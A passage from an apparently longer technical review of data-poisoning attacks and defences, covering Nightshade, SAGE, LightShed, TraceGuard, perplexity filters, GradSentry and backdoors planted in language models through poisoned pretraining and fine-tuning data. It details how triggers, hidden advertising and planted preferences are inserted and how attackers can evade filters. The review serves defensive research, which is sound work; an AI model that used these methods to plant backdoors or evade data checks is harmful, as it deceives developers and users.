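
EPIC works well as a defence but poorly as a detector. When Han and colleagues ran it on similar poisons, it removed about 19,400 of the 50,000 training images but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught more than three times as many poisons. This result fits Yang and colleagues' explanation, in which ineffective poisons have similar gradients and stay in the dataset, while the few effective ones are isolated. Han and colleagues don't report whether the 58 were the effective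 ones.

An attacker could try to make effective poisons with similar gradients, much as Koh and colleagues concentrated their poisons to get past distance-based filters. Yang and colleagues expect this to take too much computation or to weaken the attack, but they didn't test it.

Liu and colleagues defend against poisons without trying to detect them. They add to each training image the largest noise that barely changes the network's prediction, plus fresh random noise at every step. This disrupts gradient matching, which depends on precise pixel values. The attack's success fell from 75% to 0% across 20 poisoned datasets, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%.

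### SAGE: learning from a few verified poisons

Han and colleagues assume that an expert has already confirmed a few examples as poisoned or clean. Their default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. This is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images using a separate network trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

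For each remaining image i, SAGE computes the cosine similarity s_ij between its features and those of each verified image j, and then a weighted vote:

poison score = Σ exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_ij)

g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much more weight the closest images get. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With two poisons and 20 clean images, each poison needs about ten times the weight of a typical clean image to reach that score. At τ = 13, its similarity must be higher by ln(10)/13, or about 0.18. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one table but 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same network. At 3.5, the difference must be 0.66.

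On gradient-matching poisons with a pixel limit of 16/255, SAGE removed 897 images on average, including 480 of the 500 poisons, for a recall of 96%, a precision of 54% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5%. Training the comparison network takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.9%, which is hard to explain by the loss of fewer than 2% of the images. In the same test, a nearest-neighbour filter removed only 225 images, and accuracy was still only 90.1%. The undefended and defended networks may have been trained differently, which could also account for part of the drop in attack success. Yang and colleagues found that attack success rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200 when only the training length changed. The counts of removed poisons don't depend on how the final network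 is trained, so they are better evidence for SAGE.

The hardest part may be finding the two verified poisons. Han and colleagues cite tests by Zeng and colleagues in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisons, they would need to examine about 1,400 random images to find two. A forensic investigation after an attack might find them sooner. Choosing the clean examples evenly across classes also matters, because SAGE removed several times as many clean images when those examples came from a random sample.

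SAGE also relies on unverified poisons resembling the verified ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective, and Han and colleagues leave this case to future work. They also didn't test guided-diffusion poisons. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisons made by Bullseye Polytope, a successor to Poison Frogs, but removing those 126 still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

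## Nightshade: a loss filter on image and caption data

Nightshade is a tool for artists who want to deter companies from training image generators on their work without permission. Like unlearnable examples, it makes faint changes to images before their owner publishes them, but it is meant to damage the whole model, not mainly to make the altered data useless. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed that a generator trained on such images can draw cats when users ask for dogs. They also tested whether a high-loss filter would find the poisoned data.

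### How Nightshade alters an image

Text-to-image generators learn from images paired with captions. Most of them are latent diffusion models, in which an encoder first converts each image into a compact set of features. The diffusion model then trains on these features instead of the pixels. To make a generator confuse dogs with cats, the attacker does the following:

1. Collect captioned photographs of dogs and choose captions that focus on the word "dog", according to a public model's text encoder.
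2. Have a public generator produce typical images of cats, called anchor images.
3. Adjust the pixels of each dog photograph until its features resemble those of an anchor image, then publish it with its original caption.

Step 3 minimises

|F(x + δ) − F(a)|² + α max(d − 0.07, 0)

Here x is the photograph, δ the change to its pixels, a the anchor image and F the encoder. The visible difference d comes from LPIPS, a measure designed to match human perception. The second term is zero while d is at most 0.07, and α sets the penalty for exceeding that limit. Generating one poisoned image takes about 94 seconds on a graphics card.

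A person sees a dog with a correct caption, but the generator trains on features that resemble a cat's. The attacker computes gradients only through the encoder, not through the victim's training, so the method avoids the bilevel problem. Like Poison Frogs, it relies on the feature layers staying fixed. They usually do in latent diffusion models, because developers train the encoder first and then freeze it.

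### Why a hundred images can be enough

The attacker only has to outweigh the clean images of one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions. Even "dog" appears in about 0.1%.

Nightshade's poisons also reinforce one another. Clean photographs of dogs vary widely, so their gradients partly cancel out. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) add up to (6, 0), which has length 6, while two copies of (3, 4) add up to a gradient of length 10. Nightshade uses typical anchor images and simple captions, which make the poisons' gradients point in similar directions. When Shan and colleagues instead made poisons with Glaze, an earlier tool that disguises an artist's style, they needed 800 for a successful attack.

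The Nightshade experiments used four models. One was trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, and three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL), were each updated with 100,000 new pairs. The attack counted as successful when a CLIP classifier assigned the generated image to a concept other than the requested one, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned pairs and above 84% on all four models with 200. An attack that simply captioned cat photographs "dog" needed 750 of them to reach 85% on the pretrained models.

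The effect spread to related words. In SD-XL, 200 poisons also corrupted 94% of the images generated for the closest concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", but only 5% for unrelated ones. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 poisons each made the model worse at nearly everything. Those 25,000 poisons were 20% of the new training data.

The number of poisons needed is small partly because the pretrained models were updated on only 100,000 new pairs. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, those pairs contain about 100 dog captions, as many as the attacker adds. When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data for the model trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed grew in proportion, staying at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. At that rate, an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisons for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600,000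 dog captions. For language models, Souly and colleagues instead found that the number needed was nearly constant, at 250 documents.

### The high-loss filter

During training, a diffusion model receives a caption and the image's features with random noise added, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. A Nightshade poison should have a high loss because its features resemble a cat's while its caption mentions a dog.

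Shan and colleagues made 300 poisons for each concept and computed losses with a clean pretrained model, which they don't name. Using a clean model should favour the defender. They tested the filter both for training from scratch and for updating SD-XL, but report only one set of results, with 73% precision and 47% recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

The filter therefore found about 141 of the 300 poisons and left 159. Removing the flagged data lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%, because 159 poisons are still more than the attack needs. An attacker could compensate by publishing about 1.9 times as many images. For 100 poisons to survive, the attacker would need 89 extra images, which would take a little over two hours to compute.

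Shan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the variety of clean web data, much of which also has a high loss. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 10.9% of captioned home-page images had uninformative captions, such as "text" or "blank". Such captions alone could account for a 10% false positive rate, although datasets like LAION have already removed many of them.

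The kind of loss may also contribute. A mismatched caption probably raises a diffusion model's loss less than a wrong label raises a classifier's, because the diffusion model can predict much of the noise from the image alone.

### Checking captions against images

Dataset builders already use another filter that could catch mismatched pairs. They use CLIP to convert the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, compute the cosine similarity between them, and discard pairs that score below a threshold. At a false-positive rate of 10%, this alignment filter worked well on crude poisons but no better than the loss filter on Nightshade:

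| Filter and poison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, cat photographs captioned "dog" | 91% | 89% |
| Alignment, Nightshade | 63% | 47% |
| High loss, Nightshade | 73% | 47% |

Removing the pairs that the alignment filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues suggest that alignment models respond mostly to the overall content of an image, while a generator's encoder has to preserve fine detail. The perturbation changes the generator's features but has little effect on CLIP's. Replacing every caption with one written by an image-captioning model failed for the same reason, since the captioning model still described the poisoned photographs as dogs. A detector that looked for unusual gradients found less than 32% of the poisons, also at a false-positive rate of 10%.

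### Precision when poison is rare

If a share π of the data is poisoned, and the filter has recall R and false-positive rate F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With the loss filter's recall of 47% and false-positive rate of 10%, a million pairs would give:

| Share of poison | Poisons flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 173,900 | 63,000 | 73% |
| 1% | 4,700 | 99,000 | 4.5% |
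| 0.1% | 470 | 99,900 | 0.5% |

A precision of 73% therefore implies that about 37% of the test data was poisoned, if all three reported figures come from the same data and threshold. Shan and colleagues don't state the proportion, and the same calculation gives 27% for the alignment filter on Nightshade and 53% for that filter on crude poisons. The tests may have used different proportions, or the false-positive rates may come from separate clean data.

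In any of these cases, the reported precision would not carry over to a real dataset. With 300 poisons among 600 million pairs, the loss filter would flag 141 poisons and about 60 million clean pairs. Even on crude poisons, where the alignment filter did well, its precision would be only 8% if 1% of the data were poisoned.

A trainer with plenty of data may accept a filter with low precision, which removes many clean pairs along with the poisons. Hong and colleagues report that DataComp, a benchmark for building image-caption datasets, keeps only the 30% of pairs with the highest alignment scores. For such a trainer, the loss filter's low recall is a more serious weakness, because the filter misses enough poisons for the attack to work.

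### Losing rare clean examples

Some concepts have few clean examples. "Alien" appears in 0.0087% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, or about nine in every 100,000. Removing 10% of pairs at random would remove about one of those nine, but a high-loss filter could remove several if the model predicts unfamiliar subjects badly.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that memorising some training examples considerably improves a network's accuracy on similar-looking test examples. The effect should be largest for groups with few examples, because nothing else in the data can replace them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that filters can confuse these rare, valid examples with corrupted ones.

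Hong and colleagues measured a similar drawback of alignment filtering. On DataComp's data, the filter removed pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries at higher rates than average. Some of these groups were already underrepresented, so filtering made the imbalance worse. Shan and colleagues expect the loss filter's false positives to harm image generation too, but they didn't measure this.

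Discarding rare clean images could even help the attacker. If the number of poisoned images needed is proportional to the number of clean images of a concept, a filter that removes half of each leaves the attack about as strong as before.

### LightShed: learning the perturbation itself

Nightshade's users all apply the same public tool, so a defender can use it too. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) generated poisoned images with such tools and trained a network to recognise the perturbations. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

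*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how LightShed works. An autoencoder learns to suppress the content of an image and output only the perturbation. LightShed then measures the entropy of this output, a measure of how varied its values are. A clean image should produce an almost blank output with low entropy, so LightShed flags an image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimated perturbation from the flagged image.

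This is possible because the perturbations have a regular structure. Martin and colleagues found that Nightshade and Glaze change images along patterns already prominent in them, rather than adding evenly spread noise. Applying both tools to an image made the changes easier to detect.

LightShed's low false-positive rate matters most when poison is rare. Even if its true false-positive rate were 0.01%, its precision would be 91% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, compared with a precision of 0.5% for the loss filter. But LightShed learns from examples made with known tools, so its results don't show that it would detect a very different perturbation.

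Shan and colleagues point out that a trainer who detects and discards the poisoned images is no longer training on the artist's work, so detection alone wouldn't defeat Nightshade's purpose. LightShed's removal step is a bigger problem for artists because it makes the images usable for training again. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze more than 8.8 million times in total. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge announcement that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used without consent.

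### TraceGuard: looking for poisons that work together

A filter that examines one image-caption pair at a time can miss a pattern spread across many pairs. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned images containing a logo, which train a generator to add the logo to the images it generates without any trigger. Each poisoned image can match its caption, so an alignment score reveals little, but a detector that compares several images can detect the repeated logo.

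Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, look for properties that poisons can't lose without becoming less effective. A small group of poisons has to push the model's weights in similar directions. In a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

g₁ · g₂ = (h₁ · h₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

where h is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Suppose δ₁ · δ₂ is 6. If h₁ · h₂ is 0.8, the gradients have a dot product of 4.8. An attacker who makes the inputs less similar, with a dot product of 0.1, reduces this to 0.6, so the two poisons reinforce each other much less.

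The defender can't compute these gradients before training, so TraceGuard uses CLIP's features to look for indirect signs of them. For each image-caption pair, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions also resemble this pair's caption, then does the same starting from the caption. It also looks for phrases that recur across the dataset and tests whether deleting one makes a caption fit its neighbours better.

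TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. To decide how much to remove, it compares the average count inside and outside each suspicious group. It chooses the group with the highest p(c − 2), where c is the difference between the two averages and p is the group's share of the data. For example, a 5% group with a difference of 3.5 scores 0.075, while a 10% group with a difference of 2.6 scores 0.06, so TraceGuard starts with the smaller group. It can then adjust the group using shared phrases or sharp drops in the measurements.

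Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. An alignment filter removed 36.5% of the poisons and 4.6% of the clean pairs. If 1% of the data were poisoned, only about 16% of the pairs TraceGuard removed would be poisons. When the data contained no poison, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the pairs in datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed-source dataset.

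High recall didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, but, as with Nightshade, the remaining poisons were enough for the attack to succeed 94% of the time after filtering.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. Changing both the images and the wording of BadCLIP++ poisons reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but also reduced the attack's success without any defence from 87% to 8%, as their theory predicts. A text-guided backdoor was a counterexample, because using two alternative phrasings reduced recall to 13% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

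TraceGuard wasn't tested on Nightshade. The most similar attack it was tested on is Shadowcast, which perturbs images while keeping the text plausible. TraceGuard found all of Shadowcast's poisoned samples, while the alignment filter found none. But TraceGuard relies on CLIP's features, which Nightshade's perturbations barely change, so it may not detect Nightshade as well.

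## Language models: perplexity filters and poisoned text

Plain text has no image to compare it with, so the simplest filter for a language model's training data measures how predictable each document is. The defender runs the document through a trained language model, the reference model, and computes its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the average loss is the same as if the model had given every token a probability of 1 in 20. Because perplexity rises with average loss, filtering out high-perplexity documents is the same as filtering out documents with high average loss under the reference model.

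### Gibberish and odd words

Perplexity filters work best on text that no model could predict. In the attack by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contains some ordinary text, a trigger, and then hundreds of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can have an expected loss below ln 200,000, or 12.2 per token, on these random tokens. Ordinary web text has a loss of about 3 to 4, so almost any threshold would catch these documents. Souly and colleagues left data filtering to future work.

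A single odd word is harder to find because perplexity depends on the average loss over the whole text. Suppose a 20-token review has an average loss of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20.1, and an attacker inserts a rare word with a loss of 12. The average loss rises to 3.43 and the perplexity to 30.8. In a 1,000-token document with the same average loss, the word raises the perplexity only to 20.3.

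Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, tested a perplexity filter on Hindi text classifiers. Their attacks insert either an uncommon word or a short, natural sentence into up to 10% of the training examples and change the labels. The filter flags an example if its perplexity exceeds the 95th percentile of a clean validation set, so it should flag about 5% of clean examples. On their film-review dataset, that is about 112 clean reviews, compared with at most 247 poisons. They ran the filter with three different reference models and measured how often the backdoor still worked after retraining, averaged over three datasets and three classifiers:

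| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Added sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

The filter roughly halved the attacks' success but stopped neither. Layek and colleagues don't report recall, so it's unclear how many poisons it removed. The triggers raised perplexity by only 0.6 and 1.2 on average, and whether that pushes a sentence over the threshold depends on how much perplexity varies among clean sentences. In the attack results, three pairs of supposedly separate runs have success rates and clean accuracies that match to four decimal places, which suggests copying errors.

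An older defence, ONION, uses perplexity to filter the input of a trained model, deleting any word whose removal makes the text much more predictable. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four backdoor attacks. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

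ONION reduced the success of a rare-token trigger from 84.6% to 5.9% on WebQA, which consists of short questions, but only from 98.8% to 96.4% on CoQA, where each question comes with a passage. The longer text may have diluted the trigger's effect on perplexity, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the same attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time against ONION on FreebaseQA, which has no passages. Another attack rewrites the whole input in the style of the Bible, leaving no single odd word to delete, and its success rate stayed above 92% on all four datasets.

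### Fluent poison

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, not whether the text is true or whether the developer would want a model to imitate it. Poison Fountain's deliberately wrong documents, for example, were more predictable than curated web text.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found a larger difference in instruction data, the pairs of requests and responses used to turn a language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 pairs, of which 25 contained subtle advertising for a fictitious company. When asked to summarise product reviews, the model promoted the company in 69.4% of its answers. A smaller model trained on the first model's outputs did so in 76.9% of its answers, although its training data contained none of the attacker's examples.

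The poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the benign ones. These figures correspond to losses of about 2.05 and 2.65 per token, so a filter that drops high-loss text would tend to remove benign responses first. However, Chaudhari and colleagues compared only the averages and did not run a filter. They also used Gemma2-27B both to write the poisoned responses and to measure perplexity. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so the gap might be smaller with a different reference model.

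A low-loss filter might catch these poisons, but it would also catch harmless text written by language models, which is now common in instruction data. Other automatic checks did not separate poisoned responses from clean ones. A toxicity classifier scored both at zero, and a language model asked to rate bias gave both similar scores. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend written rules for each task, such as a ban on suggesting other products in a review summary. These rules can catch fluent poison, but only if the defender has anticipated that kind of bias.

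In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for a chosen person, country or religion in models by fine-tuning them on short, ordinary-looking answers. They tried 11 data-level defences, but none stopped the attack consistently, even when another model paraphrased every answer. None of the 11 was a perplexity filter, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, with no clean examples for comparison.

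### Gradient matching on text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied the gradient matching of Witches' Brew to language models, to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and adds text whose gradient resembles that of the pair. The pair never appears in the training data, so nobody could find it by searching the data.

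The main difficulty is that text is discrete. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but an attacker can only replace a token with a different one. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because the 49,136-token vocabulary in these experiments allows about 10³⁰⁰ passages of 64 tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore optimise a weighted blend of tokens at each position, which can change smoothly, and convert the blends into real tokens at the end, losing some of the match.

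They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and checked whether the secret response was among each model's most likely continuations of the secret prompt. A model that had never seen the poison would have a 20/49,136 (0.04%) chance of ranking any given random token among its top 20 predictions. The chance of doing this for four separate one-token secrets is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The results for a 360-million-parameter model reached about this level of significance when poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, or about 150,000 out of 5 billion.

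The attack had a measurable effect with as little as 0.001% poison, and larger models were more susceptible. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But finding a token among the top 20 predictions is weaker evidence of control than making the model produce it. Putting the secret pair directly in the training data worked better, although a developer can block a model from repeating its training text. The dataset owner also needs to know the victim's tokenizer and train a similar model first. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives later fine-tuning.

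The poisoned passages are jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard text-quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would easily remove them, but they report a perplexity of only 8.6, which would be normal or low for fluent text. That figure may be the average loss, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400. Because they give no filter threshold and no perplexity for clean text, the classifier result is better evidence that the passages are easy to filter out.

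Gradient-generated text, at least in this form, is much easier to detect than gradient-generated images. An image can be changed too slightly for people or filters to notice, but even the smallest change to a text replaces a whole token.

### What 250 documents ask of a filter

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size up to 13 billion parameters. They based this on 72 training runs, three for each setting. They counted an increase of 50 in the perplexity of a model's output as success, and with 250 documents the trigger raised it by more than 200.

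Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In Phantom Transfer, however, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

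The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion. If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. Even a filter that caught every poison would also flag many clean documents:

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 million | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 155,000 | 0.16% |
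| 0.0001% | 155 | 62% |

A developer may be willing to discard 5% of a large web dataset without inspecting it, as with the image-caption pairs in Nightshade. But nobody could read 7.7 million documents to find out whether an attack had occurred.

Recall is a separate problem. If an attacker plants exactly 250 documents, a filter with 60% recall would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. For 250 documents to survive, the attacker must plant 2,500 if recall is 90% and 25,000 if it is 99%. High recall makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and how much harder depends on how easily the attacker can publish text that ends up in the dataset.

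A defender could also watch the loss during training, since backdoored images often reach a low loss early. That method measures the loss on the same examples again after the network has learned the trigger. In these pretraining runs, each poisoned document appeared only once, so a defender who measured each document's loss just before the model trained on it would miss at least the poisoned documents that appeared before the model learned the backdoor.

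The pretraining experiments tested only two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report that later fine-tuning removed their pretraining backdoors, although they tested this on a smaller scale than commercial training. A developer may therefore remove some backdoors without finding the poisoned text.

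### GradSentry: the spread of a gradient

Zhao and colleagues designed GradSentry for fine-tuning data. It examines the gradient that each example would produce in the model's output layer, which converts internal features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix:

G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

At each position t, p_t is the list of predicted probabilities, e_t is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and h_t is the vector of internal features. Each token contributes one direction to the matrix. GradSentry measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions:

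1. Compute G for one example and keep an eighth of its rows and columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, which measure the strength of the matrix in its main directions, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
3. Compute the spectral entropy, −Σ p_j ln p_j, and divide it by ln 16 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
4. After scoring all the examples, find the peaks for low and high scores, and put the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
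5. Remove every example above the threshold.

For example, with only four singular values, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.42. Shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.96, so GradSentry would flag the second example. Doubling the whole gradient wouldn't change either result, so a poison with a low loss, and hence a small gradient, can still have a high score.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to teach the model both the normal task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. In the 16 combinations on which ONION did badly, with 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%. Its F1 score was at least 97% on three datasets but only 70–73% on WebQA. The WebQA score for the rare-token attack implies a precision of about 56% and a false-positive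 rate of about 9%.

Recall stayed at 100% for poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, but precision was lower when poisons were rare. On datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept at least 99.4% of the examples on three and 89.4% on WebQA. Scoring an example with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 to 50 milliseconds.

These results may depend on the length of the answers. All four attacks add the same invitation to click on a link, usually to a short answer. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a clean three-token answer can have at most three nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.40. The invitation adds tokens, so more singular values can be nonzero. GradSentry may therefore be detecting longer answers as well as backdoors. Zhao and colleagues don't report a test where poisoned and clean answers have the same length, as they could if the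 attack worked advertising into a review summary.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence and diluted each poison with ordinary text. Recall remained at 100%, but the diluted poisons still contained the invitation to click. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could instead optimise the poisons directly for low entropy, although this would be difficult with discrete text. They didn't test this attack.

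GradSentry has also not been shown to work for pretraining. Even at 0.06%, the lowest false-positive rate in the tests on clean datasets, it would flag about 93,000 clean documents out of 155 million.

### Auditing the trained model

Defenders can also test the finished model, which doesn't require them to recognise any poisoned example. Ordinary benchmarks aren't enough, because Chaudhari and colleagues found that poisoned and clean models scored similarly on them. In their attack on review summaries, the advertising never appeared in other tasks. If 76.9% of review summaries contained an advertisement, an auditor who checked two would see at least one advertisement about 95% of the time.

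Draganov and colleagues audited models that had been poisoned with Phantom Transfer to prefer Ronald Reagan. They asked each model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and had another language model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned models in every evaluation, but also flagged the clean control in 30% of evaluations. They also tried Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another at length, and it gave poisoned and clean models about the same scores.

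Direct questions worked much less well on backdoored models, which expressed a preference for Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it or look for signs of the backdoor inside the model. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, but did not test this.
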